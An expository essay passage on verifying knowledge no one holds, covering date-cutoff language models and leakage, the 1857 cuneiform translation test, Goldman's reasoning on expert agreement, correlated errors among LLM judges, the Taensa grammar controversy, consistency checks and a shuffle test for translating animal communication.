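Researchers can imitate a find like the Hittite archive, rather than wait for another, by training a language model only on text from before a certain date and testing it on what people learned afterwards. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on English text from before 1931. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version in which the text stops at 1901 and the model must produce Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity.

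The idea offers a way to test never-held competence. Nobody in 1911 had the theory, so a model that derived it from what was known then would have gone beyond every physicist alive at the time, and we could still check its answer. Sandwiching experiments can't do this, because some human has already solved their problems. But we can check the answer only because people have since worked out the theory, so the test doesn't cover problems that will always be too hard for people.

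#### What they have managed so far

The simplest test measures how surprising a model finds later events:

surprise in bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprise is higher when P, the probability that the model gives to the text, is lower. It rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that the cutoff works, but predicting events is very different from discovering something. They also showed talkie some programs in Python, a language invented some sixty years after its cutoff, and asked it to write new ones. After seeing the encoder for a simple cipher, it wrote the decoder by changing one plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were one-liners or small edits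 of the examples.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions Machina Mirabilis, a recent attempt at the 1911 test itself. Today's dated models are so weak that we would learn little from a failure. On a common-sense test, talkie scores 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. Old text is scarce, and machine transcription garbles it. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on conventional machine transcriptions gave a model only 30% of the benefit of training on human transcriptions.

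Frontier models are much stronger, but their training data includes Einstein's work, and asking them to ignore it doesn't solve the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a modern open model two rival explanations from episodes such as the discovery of quasicrystals, and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names but only 48% with the names disguised, where guessing would give 50%. It still got the disguised relativity episode right every time, perhaps because it recognised the episode. The test used only five episodes, two of them invented, so the result is better treated as a warning than as a reliable measurement.

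#### Leaks and hints

Text from after a model's cutoff date can get into its training data by accident and give it an unfair advantage when it is tested on later finds. Some old books have modern introductions, and libraries file some journals under the year of their first issue. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, but found that it contained information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to a later volume of a series that had begun before the cutoff. Talkie also contains some details of the Second World War.

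Luo and colleagues tested several dated models on 1,744 historical events. By the looser of two marking standards, talkie's chat version answered correctly on 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. The second figure understates the leakage, since the model fails to recall much of its training text. If its recall were as good for leaked events as for older ones, about 0.9/53.3, or one in sixty, of the later events had leaked into that text. Its recall of leaked events is probably worse, because they would appear less often, so the true share may be higher. That much leakage is tolerable for most purposes, but a single leaked page on general relativity could ruin the 1911 test.

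Training the model to answer questions exposes it to more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and chat with it during training, which left an earlier version speaking in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter and required almost every word in the training answers to appear in an old source passage, though Claude still wrote the initial questions.

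Experimenters can also give the answer away by choosing which observations to show the model, because they know which ones mattered. They would also have to count the model's failures. A model that produced a thousand theories of gravity, including Einstein's, would have shown imagination, but someone in 1911 would still have needed a way to pick the right one. Even a clean success would only make the model's next theory more believable, and that theory would still need an experiment to test it.

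#### Consulting the dead

Historians hope to question dated models much as a field linguist questions people. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* describes work in Zurich and Mannheim on reconstructing what people of a period believed. The Zurich group's Ranke-4B models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and SourceForge describes them as potential "aggregate witnesses" to the writing of their time.

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can answer questions as people of the past would have, which no living person can do reliably. They wrote 866 questions from 187 texts dating from 1831 to 1930, asking for the kind of answer that, for example, an American fashion writer of the 1870s might have given. They used genuine passages as the answer key. Because a question may have many good answers, they collected several genuine ones for some questions and scored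 each as though a model had written it. They set the scale so that these scores averaged 90.

On writing tasks, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and talkie's chat version 32.9. The strongest modern models were good at sounding like the right decade, but they overdid it, with misplaced *thees* and *thous* and overly pious women. Talkie did best when models were measured by the probability they gave to genuine passages compared with false ones, but it preferred the genuine passage on only about a quarter of the questions that asked for a passage to suit a particular writer or setting. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model is yet a firm basis for research of this kind.

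Like semi-speakers, the models were better at recognising good work than at producing it. When Underwood and colleagues put a reasoning model's weak answers beside genuine ones, the model rejected its own 71% to 84% of the time. This is encouraging for checking, but the model had a genuine passage for comparison, which someone with a new Mutsun sentence lacks.

A dated model is also an unusual informant because it blends writers who disagreed, most of them educated people writing for print. Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that 1930 is only the latest date of the texts talkie was trained on, so talkie's answers don't come from any one year. More importantly, a dated model's answers have no authority because, unlike a fluent speaker, it only predicts what the community would have said. Its predictions need checking like any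 other reconstruction.

Most dormant languages have too little text to train such a model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained one for Polish on 3.1 billion words from before 1918. Even at 300 words a page, Harrington's notes would hold at most about 30 million words, many of them not in Mutsun.

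## Agreement between independent workers

Some guesses about a lost language will never be settled by a surviving page or a later find. One way to check them is to have several people do the same work separately and compare their answers. There are usually many ways to get something wrong, so people who work separately will seldom make the same mistake, and their agreement is evidence that they are right. This evidence is stronger the more independently they worked.

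### The cuneiform test of 1857

In the 1850s Edward Hincks, an Irish clergyman, and Henry Rawlinson, a British soldier and diplomat, both claimed that they could read Akkadian, the language of ancient Assyria and Babylon. Nobody had understood its wedge-shaped writing, *cuneiform*, for about 1,700 years. Hincks had started in 1846 with inscriptions that gave the same text in Old Persian and Akkadian. He found the names of Persian kings in both versions and used them to work out roughly how more than a hundred Akkadian signs sounded.

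Other scholars were suspicious because, by the two men's account, one sign could stand for several syllables, so a determined translator might find whatever he was looking for. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Mystery of the World’s Oldest Writing System Remained Unsolved*, one critic calculated that the eight signs Hincks read as "Nebuchadnezzar" could be read in 393,216 ways. Sceptics also argued that the Assyrians themselves could never have read such a script (Torres Torres, *El desciframiento de la escritura cuneiforme*, 2007).

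William Henry Fox Talbot, a pioneer of photography who had recently taken up Assyrian, thought of a test. Rawlinson was preparing to publish a translation of an 800-line inscription about the wars, hunts and temples of King Tiglath-Pileser I. Talbot obtained an early copy of the signs, made his own translation, and in March 1857 sent it to the Royal Asiatic Society in London in a sealed packet. He pointed out that if scholars agreed with Rawlinson's version only after seeing it, doubters would put this down to Rawlinson's reputation. He also thought the inscription suited the test because it changed subject abruptly and contained many names and specific facts, so two people who were guessing would be unlikely to agree.

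The Society also asked Rawlinson, Hincks and Julius Oppert, who had been on a French expedition to Babylon, for sealed translations. Hincks got his copy late and had only 18 days, in which he finished 28 of the 54 paragraphs. Oppert finished 21, working from an imperfect copy of his own. In May a small group of examiners opened the packets. Smithsonian magazine notes that none of them considered himself an expert in Semitic languages, the family that includes Akkadian, so they could not say whether a translation was right. They only compared the versions with one another. In the Royal Asiatic Society's printed report, the examiners Henry Milman and George Grote stressed that they would "pronounce no judgment whatever on the earlier processes of the discovery".

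The translators had mostly found the same events in the text, often in nearly the same words. Some of the details varied more.

| Detail | Rawlinson | Hincks | Talbot | Oppert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A land that withheld tribute | Comukha | Qummukh | Kummikhi | Dummukh |
| A storm god | Vul | Iv | Yem | Ao |
| Cities taken in Kharia | 27 | Not translated | 25 | Not translated |
| Animals the king hunted | Wild buffaloes | Wild elephants | *Amsi* | Not translated |

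Assyriologists now read the god's name as Adad, so all four men were wrong about its sound, although they had recognised the same god. *Amsi*, which Talbot left untranslated, means "elephant", as Hincks thought. Rawlinson, who was more famous than Hincks, translated it incorrectly.

Milman and Grote were struck by how well the numbers matched, with few exceptions, such as the number of cities in Kharia. But Gardner Wilkinson, another examiner, acknowledged that Assyrian scribes wrote numbers with special signs instead of spelling them out. Agreement on numbers therefore showed little about whether anyone could read the syllables.

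Names were a better test of that. Three of the translators had worked through a list of 39 countries, and the Society's president, H. H. Wilson, wrote that they read them "in the same manner exactly", with one or two doubtful exceptions. His own table has more exceptions than that. One country appears as Likhanuhi, Tarkanabi and Nukhanabat, and several others differ noticeably. Still, most of the names match closely, and all three men wrote *Miliatruni*, which nobody would arrive at by chance.

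Wilson cautioned that the agreement on names was "no doubt, in part at least, owing to their adoption of the values" that Rawlinson and Hincks had proposed earlier. Two people who use the same table of signs will spell a name the same way even if the table is wrong.

The translators may have shared more than the table. Wilkinson wrote that they had worked without any communication with each other. But Smithsonian magazine reports that in 1854 a curator at the British Museum sent Rawlinson a 12-page extract from Hincks's notebooks without asking Hincks. Nobody knows whether Rawlinson used it. The examiners found that these two men's translations matched most closely and mentioned that they had studied the subject longest. Their longer study is a reasonable explanation for the match, but the extract could also have contributed, and sealing the packets three years later would not have removed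 its influence.

Even so, the test was good evidence against the charge that translators could find whatever they liked, because four translators doing that should have found four different stories. It was weaker evidence that the sign values they shared were right. Better evidence for that was the source of the values, and the fact that they produced names of nations already known from the Bible and other ancient writings.

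Where the translations differed most, each translator had often marked the passage as uncertain. They evidently had some idea of where they were unreliable, which is useful to a reader who can't check the translation.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose two translators each choose among ten possible readings of a word. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors fall evenly on the nine wrong readings. If they work independently, both are right 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. They choose the same wrong reading 9 × (0.4/9)² = 1.8% of the time. So they agree on 37.8% of words, and when they agree they are right 36/37.8 = 95% of the time. For any accuracy p and number of readings k, the formula is

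P(right | agree) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/(k − 1))

Now suppose the second translator copies the first 30% of the time and otherwise works alone. When the second copies, they always agree but are right only 60% of the time. Overall, they agree on the right reading 0.7 × 36% + 0.3 × 60% = 43.2% of the time, and on a wrong one 0.7 × 1.8% + 0.3 × 40% = 13.2% of the time. When they agree, they are now right 43.2/56.4 = 77% of the time. Copying makes them agree more often, on 56% of words instead of 38%, but makes their agreement less reliable. Someone who saw only the answers might take the extra agreement as a sign of quality.

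Two people can also make the same mistake without copying. If a word has one tempting wrong reading and every error falls on it, two independent translators will both choose it 16% of the time, and when they agree, they will be right only 36/52 = 69% of the time. Yes-or-no questions have the same problem because they have only one wrong answer. It is therefore better to ask people for specific names and facts, as Talbot's test did, than to ask whether they approve of a sentence.

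Agreement also helps less on hard questions. If each translator is right only 20% of the time, an answer they agree on is right 36% of the time, even with ten possible readings, no copying and evenly spread errors. That is an improvement, but the answer is still probably wrong. All these figures depend on knowing how accurate each translator is and how much they copy. For new Mutsun, or a problem beyond any human's ability, we would have to guess both.

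### How a layperson can weigh experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence, starting with the experts' arguments. A layperson often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but may notice that one expert has a reply to every objection and the other has none. Goldman thinks laypeople should use this evidence carefully, since a polished speaker can seem better informed than they are. The debate experiments support his concern.

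A layperson can also ask whether other experts agree, or look for signs that other experts consider someone competent, such as a degree. They can then check whether the expert has something to gain. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect, because anyone the layperson asks will probably have it too.

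Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. Most people today can't work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether one happens. An astronomer who keeps predicting eclipses correctly clearly knows something. But a layperson often has no way to look up an expert's record.

#### When numbers add nothing

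A larger group of experts does not always provide stronger evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as the guru.

He shows why with Bayes' rule. Suppose we already know that expert X believes a claim, and then learn that Y believes it too. Y's belief multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

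P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

A blind follower agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so the factor is 1/1 = 1 and the odds don't change. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y follows X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. Y's agreement raises the odds that X is right only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y agrees 80% of the time when X is right and 40% of the time when X is wrong, for example, Y's agreement doubles the odds.

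Y could do this by reaching the belief without X, for instance by running a separate experiment. Y could also hear X's reasons, look for flaws that X had missed and find none. People can therefore learn from each other and still provide some independent evidence. Talbot took his sign values largely from Hincks and Rawlinson, but he had to use those values to make sense of 800 lines, and might have noticed if they had kept producing nonsense.

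The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople could assume experts were independent unless they had evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often share influences. His caution seems even more appropriate for language models, which are trained on much of the same text.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind the guru example isn't true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. There is at least one plausible exception. Ten violinists who believe whatever a violin maker tells them about varnish add nothing to her testimony. But if each of them chose her over several other makers after playing their instruments, that choice is some evidence that she knows her trade.

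### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers often have several models judge the same output and take the majority verdict. By Goldman's reasoning, this helps only if a second model would often reject what the first wrongly accepts. That is less likely when the models have *correlated errors*, which are mistakes that several judges or models share because they share sources, training or assumptions.

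Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. On the leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On the other, which had 349 models and usually more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some of this agreement is probably due to tempting wrong answers that would attract people too, but that doesn't make it any more reliable.

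More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure of similarity has the form

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong 82% of the time. Without it, all accurate models would look alike. Goel and colleagues also accounted for which wrong answer each model preferred and how strongly.

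Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model got more of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right (51% against 41%).

Kim and colleagues tested using one model as a judge, with its answers serving as the answer key for other models. The judge overrates weaker models because it accepts the mistakes they share with it. It underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong wherever its own are wrong. This is a serious problem for recognising competence that no human has ever had.

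#### Panels of judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families had to decide, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges is worth

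k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the first dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13 = 2.2 votes. More judges with the same correlation could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same ability would have been right about 99.99% of the time. Differences in how hard the questions were explained little of the shortfall.

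The answer key in this study is an opinion, based on what most people answered. On just over half of the questions that all nine judges got wrong, the judges reported a contradiction where most people didn't. They may have been using a looser definition of "contradiction", which would be a different kind of mistake from misunderstanding the sentences.

Other panels have also had disappointing results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a majority vote among 15 models, and *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible jury of three from five small models.

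| Panel | Majority vote (% right) | Best single model (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first dataset | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Kohli, second dataset | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Kohli, third dataset | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| *SLMJury*, best jury of three | 89.61 | 89.55 |

On 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong option often won the vote.

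This comparison is somewhat unfair to panels, because finding the best model requires an answer key. Someone without a key might have to pick a judge at random. On Kohli's first dataset the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel's 72.0% was a worthwhile gain, though a panel of independent judges would have reached about 94%.

### Consistent wrong answers

People without an answer key may also put the same question to a model in several ways and trust the answers that stay the same. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, counted the errors that get past this check and looked at whether a second model would catch them. They took 800 finance questions, mostly from professional exams, and altered them in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating the question or adding irrelevant text. Then they put the questions to GPT-5.5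 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Sixty percent of the wrong answers were highly consistent, scoring at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. In 78% of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, so raising the threshold made little difference.

Consistency was still informative. By the study's counts, about 6% of the consistent answers were wrong, compared with about 34% of the inconsistent ones. Keeping only the consistent answers would retain 90% of all answers and cut the error rate by about a third. But the retained answers would still include most of the errors, so it would be dangerous to treat them as checked.

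A second model from another company would catch many of these if the two failed independently. Zhang and colleagues calculated that independent failures would have produced about 45 shared errors on the 4,264 test items the models had in common. Both models were wrong on 282 items and consistently wrong on 159 of those, which is still 3.5 times the number expected from independent failures. Some of the excess must come from questions that are hard for any model, and these results are for finance and may not carry over to other subjects.

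### Making model judges more independent

Choosing judges from different companies seems to help only a little. In the leaderboard data from Kim and colleagues, models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. That difference is small compared with how often models from different companies gave the same wrong answer. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Alternative internal designs may not make errors much more diverse either, according to a preliminary comparison by Goel and colleagues that included Mamba, an alternative to the usual design of language models.

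*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of judge, decision models. Errors were correlated across the two kinds, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training or unwritten grading conventions might explain this, but the data aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. The study also covers only two decision models.

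Another possibility is to measure how different models are and choose the most varied panel. Ideally we would pick judges whose errors don't overlap, but as *SLMJury* points out, that requires knowing their errors in advance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a partial way around this. They had 38 models answer open-ended prompts and used a compression program, like the ones that shrink computer files, to compare their answers. If C(x) is the compressed length of one answer and C(xy) that of two answers joined together, the distance between them is

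(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If two answers compress to 100 bytes each and to 150 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.5. If they share enough structure to compress to 110 bytes together, the distance is 0.1. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that the answers' length and mix of characters would explain.

Pairs of models that were further apart shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the average correlation was only −0.22. Under majority vote, five-model panels chosen for their distance from one another gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other panels of similar ability, and slightly more right ones. Once this distance was controlled for, differences in the answers' meaning did not predict fewer shared errors. Calculating the distance doesn't require an answer key, which makes it attractive for outputs that nobody can score.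 But the evidence that it reduces shared errors comes from questions with known answers, so using it elsewhere is an extrapolation.

More sophisticated ways of combining votes help only a little. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and estimating each judge's typical mistakes, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when given the correct answers. Looking for contradictions can expose some shared errors, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this fails when the models' shared errors are consistent with one another.

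People may be more independent of one another than models are. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same three datasets, about twice as many as the models. This is encouraging for subjects in which people have at least partial competence, but adding independent opinions from people who can only guess has little benefit.

Giving judges different evidence may also help, since reaching a belief from separate sources is one of Goldman's routes to independence. With Mutsun, one group of learners could work only from Arroyo's sentences and another only from Harrington's notes. If both groups arrived at the same verb ending, the habits of one family or the hearing of one fieldworker could not easily explain their agreement. Each group would have less to learn from, so it would probably leave more questions unanswered.

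Two models could divide the notes in the same way, but they would still share everything they had learned beforehand. Both might fall back on English word order where the notes were unclear, and agree on a sentence that neither source supported. A human learner whose first language has a different word order would be a useful third opinion.

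## Internal coherence as evidence

Someone who has only one grammar, one translation or one model's answers can't compare separate workers, but can still check the work's *coherence*, the degree to which its parts support one another. In a coherent grammar, for instance, the example sentences follow the stated rules. Agreement between separate workers counts as evidence because each could have given a different answer, whereas one careful person can make a whole work coherent whether or not it is true.

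The value of coherence depends on how often wrong work would be coherent too. Finding that a work is coherent multiplies the odds that it is right by

P(coherent | right) / P(coherent | wrong)

Suppose 95% of genuine grammars are coherent, compared with 5% of wild guesses and 80% of skilful forgeries. A genuine grammar is then 19 times as likely to be coherent as a wild guess, but only about 1.2 times as likely as a skilful forgery. Coherence is therefore strong evidence that the author wasn't guessing, but it hardly helps to rule out a forgery.

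### The Taensa grammar

In 1880 Jean Parisot, a nineteen-year-old seminary student in eastern France, began publishing fragments of an unknown language. He said it belonged to the Taensa, a Louisiana people who had by then merged with their neighbours, and that he had found it in an anonymous Spanish manuscript among his late grandfather's papers. In 1882 a Paris publisher brought out the *Grammaire et vocabulaire de la langue taensa avec textes traduits et commentés* under the names of Parisot, his grandfather Jean-Dominique Haumonté, and Lucien Adam, an established scholar of American languages.

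The book looked like sound scholarship. It had 41 pages of grammar, about 600 words of vocabulary, and songs and prayers with a commentary. It appeared in a respected series, with an introduction by a linguist who worked for the United States government. According to New America's *Tongue Twisters* (2019), linguists were excited because the language hardly resembled any other in the region. This also made the book hard to check, since they had no related language to compare it with.

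In 1885 the American ethnologist Daniel Brinton, who had quoted one of the songs in print two years earlier, called the book a deception. His best evidence came from facts about Louisiana. The songs put sugar maples in its swamps, and the calendar named a month after the whiteness of snow. In a marriage song, a Choctaw chief comes from a land of wild rice ten days up the river, boasts of his cows, and has bulls pull a cart of presents. The real Choctaws lived close to the Taensa, and nobody in the region had kept draft animals before Europeans came. French missionaries who knew the Taensa around 1700 had also written that the tribe spoke Natchez, which is nothing like Parisot's language. When Adam asked for the original manuscript, Parisot could not produce it.

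The Taensa language itself also aroused suspicion. New America reports that, among other things, its verbs seemed too regular and its relative clauses too European. Languages in daily use collect irregularities, so too much coherence in a grammar can be a sign that it was invented. Most linguists have since concluded that Parisot and a friend, A. Dejouy, made the language up, and *The Taensa Trick* (Mayeux, 2023) still treats it as a hoax. Mayeux told New America that linguists would catch it much faster today because they know more about the rules natural languages follow.

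In *The Mysterious Taensa Grammar*, Bowern (2018) argues that the grammar may be genuine after all. Her main evidence is that the words follow rules that the grammar misses. Someone who had invented the language would presumably have known those rules. For example, the plural of *mart*, perhaps "stockade", is *martigi*, with an extra vowel after the two consonants, while *konswar*, "horse", becomes *konswaryi*. The grammar lists the endings without explaining the choice. Parisot also explained *givvorte*, "stranger", as having a repeated consonant, which breaks his own rule for repetition. Bowern thinks that a prefix *gis-* turned *vorte*, "come", into "one who comes", and that its *s* became *v* before another *v*.

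This argument is clever, but people often follow patterns they haven't noticed, and one student may have invented forms that the other described. Bowern accepts that the missing manuscript and the lack of words borrowed from Mobilian, the region's trade language, look suspicious. She answers some of Brinton's points by noting that maples and ice do occur in northern Louisiana, and that foods such as sugar cane would be a problem only if the manuscript were early. She also thinks the Taensa may have spoken more than one language. That is possible, but the missionaries' reports still seem better evidence than the missed rules, because using them doesn't require guessing how a forger would behave.

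### What a contradiction proves

Coherence is most useful as evidence when it fails, because people can know that at least one of two contradictory statements is false without knowing which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this idea to models that outperform every human. Software testers had long faced a similar problem with programs whose correct output nobody knows. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) describes one solution, *metamorphic testing*, in which the tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output.

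If we take a chess position that no grandmaster can evaluate, swap the colours of the pieces, flip the board and let the other side move, we get an equivalent position. A program that gives the player to move a 60% chance of winning in one version and 40% in the other is wrong about at least one.

We can also calculate a minimum size for the error. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening. These should add up to 100% but add up to 110%, so at least one is off by 5 points or more. Similarly, suppose a model answers 1,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions, where some combinations of answers within each pair are contradictory. If it contradicts itself on 120 pairs, at least 120 of its 2,000 answers, or 6%, are wrong. We can calculate these minimums without an answer key, so contradictions are one of the few kinds of evidence that apply directly to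 never-held competence.

Finding no contradiction puts no upper limit on how wrong a system's answers could be. The chess program would pass the mirror check if it called every position even. A forecaster that gave every event a 50% chance would never contradict itself about an event and its opposite, but it would fail a check on three teams competing for the same cup, because they can't each have a 50% chance of winning. More checks leave fewer ways to be wrong, but false beliefs that fit together can pass all of them. People can also test only the relationships they know, and on problems far beyond human ability, they might know only superficial ones.

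Removing a contradiction doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. If the model gives one right answer and one wrong one, a developer can make it consistent by changing either.

### Consistent models that repeat mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 to see whether those that contradict themselves less also make fewer mistakes. They had each model produce something and then judge its own work. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered the rewritten question. In another, it gave an example of something, listed the example's attributes, and then judged whether they applied. One Gemini model listed several attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, including that it was clearly marked, and then said that not all of them were true of it.

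Twelve such tests covered 491 concepts. The models differed widely in consistency, and their scores on the original questions didn't explain the differences. Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency on medical concepts with how often each model repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed in earlier model answers. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for scores on a medical exam. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model with a consistency of 0.7 would have about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake than one at 0.5, by the fitted formula.

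One possible reason is that some models tend to approve whatever they see. Such a model would look consistent on many of the tests and would also approve its own mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate consistency from this tendency to approve. The association was also much weaker when they left out one test, in which a model gives a right answer for an incomplete reason and then judges it. With only ten models and no causal experiment, the results are not enough to conclude that making a model more consistent makes it worse.

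Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept predicted neither more nor fewer mistakes. In the October 2026 study of finance questions, consistent answers were right more often, but that study compared individual answers to reworded questions, so both results can be true. Repeating a question may help someone decide which of a model's answers to trust, but a high consistency score is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

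### Round-trip translation

To test a model's consistency as a translator, we can have it translate an English sentence into Mutsun, then translate the result back into English without seeing the original. Anyone who reads English can compare the two versions. If "The woman saw a jay" comes back as "The jay was cooked", at least one of the translations is wrong, though we can't tell which.

A good match is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect round trip shows only that the translator can undo what it did. Suppose the model has learned Mason's mistake and uses *asit* for "sparrow". It will translate *asit* back into "sparrow", so the English will match even though the Mutsun word meant a jay. A translator that replaced every letter of the English with the next one in the alphabet would also do perfectly, though its output wouldn't be Mutsun. A model's good English may also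 hide errors in the Mutsun when it translates back.

The check is better if someone other than the model translates the text back. A learner who had worked only from Arroyo's sentences would be unlikely to share a code the model had made up, but might share errors both had picked up from the old sources. Starting from Mutsun also helps, because if the model translates one of Solórsano's sentences into English and back, we can compare the result with what a fluent speaker said. This is a held-out test if the model hasn't seen the sentence before.

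### The shuffle test

Nobody has ever been competent to judge translations of animal communication, such as whale calls, so translators have no old notebooks to consult. A model can easily produce fluent English that has nothing to do with the sounds. Researchers can play recordings to animals and watch how they react, but this may harm the animals. Sperm whales, for example, broke off their foraging dives after hearing killer whale calls.

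*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test that needs only the English translation. The conversation is split wherever the speaker changes, and the model translates each turn without access to the others. A judge then reads the translated turns in their original order and in a different order, and picks the version that makes more sense. The model must translate each turn separately because it could invent a coherent story if it had the whole conversation.

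For a conversation of k turns, the loss is

loss = (1 / (k! − 1)) × Σ ρ(original order, other order)

The sum runs over every order except the original, and ρ is 1 if the judge prefers the other order and 0 if not. The score is 1 minus the loss.

Paradise and colleagues give an imaginary four-turn conversation as an example. A young whale asks its mother to go for a dive. The mother replies that they have just eaten and surfaced only ten breaths ago. The young whale says it was fifty breaths, and the mother agrees to go after ten more. Four turns can be arranged in 24 orders, so there are 23 alternatives to the original. If the judge preferred two of them to the original, the loss would be 2/23, or about 0.09, and the score would be 0.91.

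A translator that made up each turn without regard to the sounds should average about 0.5, because its turns would be no more likely to make sense in one order than another. But it could score well on a single conversation by luck. If the judge ranks the 24 orders consistently, the original has a 3 in 24 chance of landing in the top three, so invented translations would score at least 0.91 about 12% of the time. Over 100 four-turn conversations, the average would seldom differ from 0.5 by more than 0.06.

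#### How it did on known languages

To test whether the score tracks quality, Paradise and colleagues needed languages with known translations. They took ten Wikipedia articles in each of ten languages with little online text, and had fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, translate the first six paragraphs of each article one at a time. They sampled ten of the 719 alternative paragraph orders. GPT-5 compared the true order with each alternative twice, swapping which it saw first in case it favoured that one. On articles originally in English, GPT-5 had recognised the true order 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5.

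They compared the shuffle scores with marks that GPT-4 gave the translations after seeing the English versions of the articles. They also ran the test on ten languages that GPT-5 had invented to be unlike human ones. This time they ran it sentence by sentence, and they gave the translators a description of each language. The table shows the correlations between the shuffle scores and the marks, where 1 would be a perfect match.

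| What they compared | Wikipedia | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of each translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Average score of each language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For single Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54. Some of the noise came from sampling ten orders and some from English articles that weren't exact translations. Averaging removes much of this noise, so the test is much better at ranking translators over many texts than at showing whether one translation is right.

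Even the 0.96 deserves some caution. The fifteen models ranged from very weak to very strong, and almost any measure that rises with general ability would rank them roughly correctly. Separating two translators of similar quality is harder. OpenAI models also did all the translating and marking, and GPT-5 both wrote the invented languages and judged the translations from them.

#### What it misses

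A perfect translation can fail the shuffle test. If cows mostly repeat "I'm here, where are you?", the order of the turns hardly matters and the score will stay near one half. The test also needs text that people can divide into parts whose original order they know, so nobody could run it on Arroyo's alphabetised Mutsun sentences.

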